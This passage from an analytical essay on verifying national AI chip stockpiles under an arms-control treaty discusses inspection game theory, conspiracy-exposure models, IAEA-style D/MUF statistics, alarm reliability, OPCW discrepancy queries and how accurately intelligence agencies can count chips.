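The timing of inspections matters too, because a state can count the inspector's visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who spreads a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods. Suppose there is one inspection in four quarters, the state intends a single violation, and the penalty for being caught is as large as the reward for success. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should visit in the first quarter with probability 1/5. If the inspection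 is still unused, the probability should rise to 1/4 in the second quarter, 1/3 in the third and 1 in the fourth.

Overall, the inspector visits in each of the first three quarters with probability 1/5 and in the last with probability 2/5. The last quarter's probability is higher because a state that sees an early visit knows it can cheat safely for the rest of the year. If the inspector commits to the schedule, the state complies as long as an inspection remains. This is a good argument against giving a chip inspector a small annual quota of visits that the state can see being used up. The danger is smaller for a hoard of chips than for a single theft, though, because a later inspection could still find the hoard.

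The payoffs are the weak point of this theory. In the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's book, Akira Okada notes that the best inspection plan for catching a presumed cheater depends only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities, but that deterrence also depends on political ones. A red team can measure the technical quantities, but nobody can measure how much a government would value 200,000 secret chips or how severely other countries would punish it. If the penalty in the example were −5 instead of −15, the inspector would have to check half the time.

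### How long a coordinated falsification could stay secret

The red team's state pays nothing for coordination, but a real one has to tell people what to falsify, and any of them might reveal it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled this risk. If N people know a secret and each has a probability p of exposing it in a year, deliberately or by accident, the probability that it has come out after t years is

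L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, the Tuskegee study that withheld treatment from men with syphilis, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The first two cases gave a p of about 4 in a million per person per year, and the FBI case gave 245 in a million. Using the lowest value, Grimes calculated that at most 1,257 people could be involved in a secret for ten years with no more than a 5% risk of exposure.

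That value is much more favourable to the conspirators than the FBI one. Putting both into the formula gives very different answers for a chip falsification:

| People who know | Years | Chance of exposure, lowest p | Chance of exposure, highest p |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 2 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.8% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4% | 89% |

A range of 4% to 89% for a thousand people over ten years is too wide to base a treaty on. The data behind it are also poor. For the surveillance case, Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff, though far fewer probably knew about the programme. If only 3,000 knew, p would be ten times higher.

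Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so an estimate of p based only on exposed cases may be too high. Grimes acknowledged this possibility but thought his other cautious assumptions outweighed it. Probably nobody can settle the matter, because the necessary data are by definition missing.

Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, also criticized the mathematics and called the research flawed. One clear mistake is that, when a secret's keepers die off, the original paper's probability that the secret has come out rises for some years and then falls. This is impossible, since an exposed secret can't become unexposed. The journal's handling editor argued in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) that the original analysis was conservative and that a re-analysis shouldn't change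 the conclusions, but a critic there disagreed. Grimes's *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021) uses a corrected version that adds up the risk over time. The correction doesn't change the table above, where the number of people stays constant.

Two of Hagen's other points matter more for a chip treaty. The first is that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. A state that hid 100,000 H100e could finish a prohibited training run long before two years had passed, and might not care much if the truth came out afterwards. The second is that leaks often fail to convince anyone. A factory worker's account of hidden chips to a reporter is only a rumour unless the worker also brings out evidence an inspector can check, such as a second ledger with serial numbers.

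The number of people who must know about the falsification may also be small. A customs officer who copies a false invoice into a database doesn't need to know that it is false. The state has to brief anyone who would otherwise notice that two records disagree, such as the accountants who see both the factory's output and the reported sales. The red team can list these people for each false data set it makes. Organisers could then report that hiding 200,000 H100e would take, say, 40 informed people in three organisations, which is more useful than a guess about conspiracies in general.

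Old records and foreign copies increase the number of people a state needs to falsify its data. If it starts lying only when the treaty begins, its reported production may suddenly drop while its memory imports keep growing, and the state will need people to invent an explanation and defend it for years. If it starts earlier to avoid the sudden drop, it has to keep the secret for longer. To change a foreign supplier's copy, it has to involve people it can't easily watch or punish.

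Such people may be more likely to talk, because the chance that someone leaks depends on what they would gain or lose by it. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's term for this, defectibility. A conspiracy is defectible if its members would lose little and gain a lot by leaving it. Grimes treats p as a fixed number, but a treaty could raise it by offering whistleblowers money, asylum and a safe way to reach the inspector. The declaring state could lower it with harsh secrecy laws, and the 100 people it trusts most are probably the least likely to accept the offer.

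## State the estimate and decide when a discrepancy counts

By this step, an inspector has figures of very different quality, from a company's annual report to a count made inside a chip plant. Merging them into one number with one error bar would hide how much the estimate depends on trusting the declaring state. It would also leave the treaty parties without an agreed way to respond when two of the figures disagree.

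### Report three figures

The earlier pooling example can serve as a model. Four party-controlled estimates averaged 700,000 H100e, with a standard error of 35,000, and one independent channel gave 1,000,000, with a standard error of 200,000. Suppose the state declares 700,000. The inspector would report, in thousands of H100e:

| Figure | Value | 95% range | Who would have to be honest |
|---|---:|---:|---|
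| Declared stock | 700 | None given | The state |
| Estimate if party-controlled sources are honest | 700 | 631–769 | The state and its firms |
| Bounds without party-controlled sources | 1,000 | 608–1,392 | Whoever runs the independent channel |

The second line leaves out the independent channel so that a reader can compare it with the third, although an inspector who trusted the state would include that channel. A gap between the first and second lines would mean the declaration doesn't fit the state's own records, perhaps because of a clerical mistake. Coordinated falsification might instead show up as a gap between those two lines and the third.

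Suppose the treaty caps the stock at 800,000 chips. The first two lines put the state under the cap, but the third line's range runs from well below the cap to well above it, so it doesn't show whether the state is complying. On this evidence, concluding that the state is complying requires trusting it, and the other parties can decide whether they are willing to do that.

The third line will often be less tidy. Its lower and upper bounds may come from different evidence. For example, the lower bound may come from chips that inspectors have checked in person, and the upper bound from foreign deliveries of memory. If the state makes its own memory and nobody has monitored its plants, there may be no upper bound. The inspector should then write "no upper bound" instead of using the one from the second line.

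### Why a wider error bar doesn't correct a chosen bias

An inspector who distrusts the 700,000 can't tell how much to increase its standard error without knowing the true stock. Doubling the standard error would give a 95% range of 563,000 to 837,000, which still excludes the true stock of 1,000,000. Including it would take a standard error of about 153,000, and if the state had reported 500,000, the range would have needed to be wider still.

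Widening the range also extends it downward, which is the wrong direction because a state under a cap has no obvious reason to claim more chips than it has. With a standard error of 153,000, the range would reach down to 400,000.

The wider error can even help the state. With the original errors and a 5% false-alarm rate, the inspector would raise an alarm if the independent reading exceeded the party-controlled average by 334,000 H100e. If the inspector distrusted the state and raised the error on that average to 150,000, the gap would have to exceed 411,000, giving the state room to understate its stock by another 77,000 H100e.

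### Worst-case bounds and Bayesian mixtures

The third line of the report is close to a worst-case bound. It allows for honest error in the independent channel and otherwise assumes that the state could have falsified the sources it controls to any extent. The main alternative is a Bayesian mixture, in which the inspector assigns a probability to falsification and updates it with the evidence.

Suppose the inspector starts with a 10% probability that the party-controlled sources are false. If they are honest, the inspector can pool all five estimates and gets about 709,000. If they are false, suppose that the true stock could equally well be anything from 700,000 to 1,300,000. An independent reading of 1,000,000 is then about 2.2 times as likely under falsification as under honesty, so the probability of falsification rises from 10% to about 20%. The result depends heavily on where the inspector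 starts:

| Probability of falsification before the reading | After the reading | Average estimate (thousands) | Chance the stock exceeds 800 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 2% | 715 | 2% |
| 10% | 20% | 766 | 18% |
| 50% | 69% | 909 | 61% |

With a starting probability of 10%, the stock is probably close to 709,000 but might be several hundred thousand higher. The average, 766,000, describes neither case well. The last column is more useful because it bears directly on the cap.

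The mixture's weakness is that nobody has a good way to choose the probabilities in the first column. No chip treaty has existed, so there is no record of how often states cheat on one. Washington and Beijing would also each choose a very different probability for the other than for itself. They could plausibly agree on the bounds, since these depend on the channel and its errors rather than on anyone's opinion of the state.

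Bounds also have a drawback, because a range of 608,000 to 1,392,000 doesn't show that some values are more likely than others. A suspicious government may plan for the top of the range. Many governments made a similar mistake with Iraq's missing material in 2002. It seems best to publish the bounds and let each party apply its own probability when it decides what to do. A party that does so should show the result for several starting probabilities, as in the table.

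### How nuclear inspectors test the operator's measurements

The IAEA has long had to check the inspected party's own accounts. *Nuclear material accountancy and data verification (the muf-d-problem)* describes how plant operators generate all the data for the material balance and inspectors verify the data with independent measurements. If the inspectors find no significant differences, they draw up the balance from the operator's data. This takes two tests, one on the differences and one on the balance itself, whose shortfall is called material unaccounted for (MUF).

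Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty*, set out the test on differences. The inspector measures n items chosen from the N that the operator declared. If O is the operator's value for an item and I is the inspector's, the D statistic is

D = N × (sum of O − I over the n items) / n

This is the average difference scaled up to the whole inventory. The standard error of D has two parts. Random errors, with variance σ_R² per item, differ from one item to the next. Systematic errors, with variance σ_S², shift every item in an inspection together, as a badly calibrated scale would. In the simplest model,

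σ_D² = N² × (σ_R²/n + σ_S²)

and the inspector raises an alarm if D exceeds about three times σ_D.

A nuclear operator who has removed material will want to overstate what is left, so the IAEA looks for a positive D. A state under a chip cap wants to understate its stock, so a chip inspector would use I − O. Suppose a state declares 1,400,000 H100e in 200 data centres. Inspectors count the chips in 20 of them, chosen at random, and find an average of 1,000 H100e more per site than the state declared. Scaling up to all 200 sites gives a D of 200,000 H100e.

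Suppose the random error is 1,000 H100e per site and the systematic error is 200. The systematic error might arise because the inspectors have slightly misjudged a chip's performance. The formula gives a standard error, σ_D, of 60,000, so D is 3.3 times σ_D and triggers the alarm. No single site would have triggered it, because a gap of 1,000 is about the size of an ordinary error.

Counting more sites lowers σ_D only up to a point. If the inspectors visited all 200, it would fall to about 42,000, and no number of repeat counts with the same systematic error could bring it below 40,000. Burr and colleagues also examine errors that grow with item size, which seems more realistic for data centres. In one of their examples, where items vary in size by about 50%, this raises σ_D by 15%.

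### What the D statistic assumes

The test needs measurements that the operator can't influence. If the state supplies the counting equipment and makes it agree with the declaration, D will be close to zero however many chips are missing from the register. Like the earlier rack checks, the test can't reveal a data centre that the state never listed.

Inspectors also need to know how large their errors are, which the IAEA estimates from earlier inspections. Burr and colleagues found that four pairs of measurements were probably too few and ten pairs from each of three to five inspection periods are usually affordable. A new chip treaty would have no earlier inspections to draw on. A state that planned ahead could also fill its first declarations with harmless mistakes so that inspectors would overestimate the normal scatter and tolerate larger differences later.

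The falsification may also change the scatter. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic (1987)* warns that detection probabilities can be far too optimistic if inspectors calculate them from the scatter they would see without falsification. In the chip example, suppose the state hides 200,000 H100e by understating all 200 sites by 1,000 each. With a threshold that gives 5% false alarms, the D test detects this about 95% of the time. But if the state hides the same amount at only ten sites, 20,000 at each, inspectors who visit 20 sites will miss all ten about a third of the time, so the probability of detection falls to 66%.

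The IAEA also tests each item separately, which is a good way to detect large falsifications in a few places. An inspector who visited one of those ten data centres would notice 20,000 undeclared H100e without any statistics. *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests* covers plans that combine this test with the D statistic. A chip inspector should probably use both, because a state facing only one test could choose the pattern of falsification which that test is worst at finding.

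A state that hides chips may falsify both the site figures and the balance. *Use of (D, MUF) and maximum-likelihood methods for detecting falsification and diversion* compares the two separate tests for this case with a likelihood-ratio test, which uses all the data at once to weigh an honest account against a dishonest one. The likelihood-ratio test did better when diversion and falsification occurred together. No test, including this one, could catch a fully consistent falsification without an independent measurement.

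In the nuclear procedure, if the D test passes, the inspector uses the operator's data for the balance, so a falsification just below the threshold enters the official account. A chip treaty shouldn't copy this step without thought. Reporting the independent figure beside the declared one, even when the test passes, would keep any gap between them visible from year to year.

### The smallest hidden stock a comparison can find

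A passed test is informative only if the reader knows how much the test could have missed. The measure of this is the detectable quantity, the smallest hidden stock that a comparison finds with a stated probability and a stated false-alarm rate.

With 5% false alarms, the threshold is again 1.645 standard errors. To be caught 95% of the time, the hidden stock has to put the expected gap another 1.645 standard errors above the threshold. Therefore

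detectable quantity = 3.29 × standard error of the difference

Burr and colleagues use the same factor, rounded to 3.3, for plutonium. To have a 95% chance of finding a loss of 8 kilograms, the amount the IAEA treats as significant, inspectors need a standard error of no more than about 2.4 kilograms.

The table applies this to the pooling example, first with the original channel and then with better ones. It also covers the stricter alarm at three standard errors. All figures are in thousands of H100e:

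| Error of the independent channel | Error of the difference | Detectable with 5% false alarms | Detectable with an alarm at 3 standard errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 203 | 670 | 940 |
| 100 | 106 | 350 | 490 |
| 50 | 61 | 200 | 280 |

With the original channel, the state could hide nearly as many chips as it declares and still escape detection one time in 20. The 300,000 chips it actually hides would trigger an alarm only 43% of the time. The red-team curves in the previous section show the chance of detection for many hidden quantities, and the detectable quantity is one point on such a curve.

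The parties could also work backwards from the number of hidden chips they consider dangerous. If that is 100,000 H100e, the difference can have an error of at most about 30,000. The party-controlled average alone has a larger error, so this comparison wouldn't be precise enough even with a perfect independent channel. The inspector would have to compare the channel with the declaration itself, which is a definite number, and the channel would need to be accurate to about 3%.

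The stricter alarm in the last column is worth using despite its drawbacks, because inspectors repeat these tests. An honest state that faces a 5% false-alarm rate every quarter has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in five years, if the errors are independent from quarter to quarter. With an alarm at three standard errors, the chance is about 3%.

### How often an alarm is right

When few states cheat, most alarms can be false even if the test has a false-alarm rate of only 5%. Suppose 1,000 declarations arrive, 50 of them from cheating states, and the test detects 80% of cheats. It catches 40 cheats, but it also flags 5% of the 950 honest declarations, or about 47. Only 46% of the 87 or so alarms are right, rather than the 95% that the false-alarm rate might suggest.

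The chance that an alarm is correct depends on the share of states that cheat. If 1% cheat, 14% of alarms are correct, and if 20% cheat, 80% are. In a treaty between two powers, this share becomes a judgement about how likely one government is to cheat, so the parties will disagree about it for the same reasons they disagree about the starting probability in a mixture.

The inspector can make alarms more reliable by raising the threshold to three standard errors. An alarm would then be right about 92% of the time, but the test would catch only 30% of the cheats. It is usually better to keep the lower threshold and respond to an alarm by running a second test. If the second test is as good as the first and their errors are independent, two alarms in a row are right 93% of the time, and the two tests together catch 64% of the cheats. Repeating the first test on the same data wouldn't achieve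 this, because the same error would probably set off both alarms.

### From a query to a formal finding

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has dealt for years with discrepancies that are mostly innocent. Its member states declare their yearly trade in certain chemicals with both industrial and military uses, and its secretariat compares each exporter's figure with the importer's. According to Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), the declarations for 2019 included 817 transfers above the reporting thresholds, and 581 of these (71%), involving 92 states, didn't match.

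At that rate, a mismatch is very weak evidence of cheating. Even if 5% of the transfers had concealed something and all of those had produced mismatches, only 7% of mismatches would have involved concealment. The secretariat reviewed the explanations for 2015 and found that the most common causes of mismatches were differences in how states applied the declaration rules (OPCW, 2017).

The secretariat therefore starts with a letter. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists the causes a state can choose from in its reply. Some are clerical errors, such as entering tonnes instead of kilograms or reading 1,500 as one and a half. Others, such as year-end shipments and free trade zones, also cause customs records to differ. For some causes the state must amend its declaration, while for others the secretariat only adjusts the comparison.

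One of the OPCW's examples shows how a query can close without a full explanation. State A declares that it exported 55 tonnes of a chemical to state B, which declares imports of 20 tonnes. The gap of 35 tonnes exceeds the 30-tonne threshold, so the secretariat writes to both states. State A finds that 20 tonnes were a different chemical and corrects its figure to 35. The remaining gap of 15 tonnes is below the threshold, so it no longer counts as a discrepancy, though nobody has explained it.

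A state can also reply "not identified", meaning that it checked its records and found no error. The state thereby confirms its original figure, and the mismatch remains unresolved. That may be tolerable for industrial chemicals, but a state hiding chips could give the same answer every year.

A chip treaty could use four steps, each with its own trigger and deadline:

1. The inspector sends a query when a gap passes the 5% threshold. The query identifies the figure in doubt without revealing which independent records the inspector holds.
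2. The state explains the gap within, say, 60 days, and supplies documents that the inspector can compare with someone else's copy. A claim that a shipment arrived in January should come with the shipping record.
3. If the explanation fails, the inspector gets further access, such as a random check of serial numbers, a visit to a plant's store of rejected chips or an inspection of an unlisted building.
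4. A formal finding requires a second independent channel or physical evidence that the state can't reconcile with its declaration.

In the pooling example, the gap of 300,000 is 1.5 standard errors, so it wouldn't trigger even a query. Suppose the inspector then improves the channel until its error is 100,000, and its estimate is still 1,000,000. The gap is now 2.8 standard errors. An honest state would produce a gap that large about 0.2% of the time, so a query is clearly justified. But one channel could still be wrong for a reason its stated error doesn't cover.

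The third step, demanding access, will cause the most argument because it sounds like an accusation. Baker observes that the IAEA investigates suspect sites much more often in states that have accepted the stronger protocol written after Iraq, where doing so is politically much easier. Routine random visits might also make investigations easier under a chip treaty, since one more visit would attract less attention.

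Deadlines matter because a state can stop answering. In November 2022, a UN disarmament official told the Security Council that the OPCW had again failed to arrange a 25th round of consultations on Syria's chemical weapons declaration (Global Issues, *‘Gaps, inconsistencies and discrepancies’ continue over Syria’s chemical weapons stance*, 2022). Twenty issues remained unresolved, and inspectors had been requesting some documents since 2019. If a chip query goes unanswered past its deadline, it should move to the next step automatically, and the inspector should keep the disputed chips within the published bounds in the meantime.

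A formal finding should claim only what the evidence supports. North Korea's plutonium samples supported a finding that its declaration was false, but not one about how much plutonium was missing. A finding about chips should likewise separate "the declaration is incomplete" from any estimate of the hidden stock.

### Whether intelligence agencies could count to within 5%

The accuracy a treaty needs depends on what the parties agree to do. Under one proposal, the United States and China would each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reaches some level of capability. Checking that chips have been destroyed is easier than checking how they are used, but each side needs a good estimate of how many the other started with.

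In an online discussion, a supporter of this proposal expected intelligence agencies on either side to estimate chip stocks to within about 5% fairly easily, and thought this would be enough for a minimal version of the deal. The supporter didn't expect either state to hide chips until quite late, so ordinary records would exist. Governments could also help by demonstrating their holdings during the negotiations.

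One respondent found this plausible, even likely, but doubted that anyone could be confident of it. Public estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differed by 50%, and the respondent saw little reason to expect intelligence agencies to do better than independent researchers within a few years. China and the United States might also reasonably distrust production records from each other's chipmakers. Time pressure would add to these difficulties.

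The reply also argued that deeper cuts need better counts. It claimed that if a treaty requires a state to destroy 90% of its chips but the count misses 5% of them, the state keeps 10% plus 5%, or 50% more than intended. This is slightly too high if the 5% refers to the true stock. Out of 100 chips, the inspector counts 95 and the state destroys 85.5. It keeps 9.5 counted chips and the 5 missed ones, and this total of 14.5 is 45% more than intended. The reply's 15 would be right if the missed chips equalled 5% of the count.

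The general point holds in either case. If the treaty destroys a fraction d and the count misses a fraction m, the state keeps 1 − d(1 − m) of its stock:

| Share the treaty destroys | Intended remainder | Actual remainder if the count misses 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 5.95% |

Overcounting is also a problem. If the inspector overcounts an honest state's chips by 5% and insists that it destroy 90% of that count, the state keeps only 5.5% of its chips. If two states had equal stocks and the inspector undercounted one by 5% and overcounted the other by 5%, they would keep 14.5% and 5.5%, so one would have more than two and a half times as many chips as the other. Neither side is likely to accept that risk without a way to dispute the count.

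The published evidence gives little support for 5% in China's case. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the think-tank report behind the reply's comparison, puts China's 2025 AI chip output at 1–4% of US production, a fourfold range. The Commerce Department's figure for Huawei was a quarter of SemiAnalysis's projection, and it was only an upper limit. The department's Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional hearing that capacity would be "at or below 200,000" chips, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*.

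Experts don't agree on what the public estimates are. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treats 800,000 chips as double the highest estimate, while The Wire China places the same number at the high end of several. Of the figures here, Kessler's is the closest to an intelligence estimate. Even if it covers fewer kinds of chip than SemiAnalysis's, the gap between the two gives little reason to think that governments already know the answer to within 5%.

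The supporter's strongest point, that nobody has yet had a treaty to cheat on, is reasonable for chips that companies make and sell openly. An agency with access to customers and suppliers could probably estimate these more accurately than Epoch AI does from public accounts. But smugglers already hide their chips from Washington. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling implies that China has a total of roughly 2 million H100 equivalents. Five per cent of that is 100,000, far less than the uncertainty about the smuggled chips alone.

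The two sides may also have different figures in mind. The second line of the report assumes that the companies that wrote the records are honest, and in that case ordinary records could support a 5% estimate. The reply's objection about distrust applies to the third line, where no one has shown that 5% is achievable for either country.

Even with 5% accuracy on the third line, a state could still cheat. If that accuracy means a 95% range of plus or minus 5%, the standard error is about 2.6% and the detectable quantity is a little over 8% of the stock. A state that hid 8% and destroyed 90% of the rest would keep about 17% of its chips instead of 10%.
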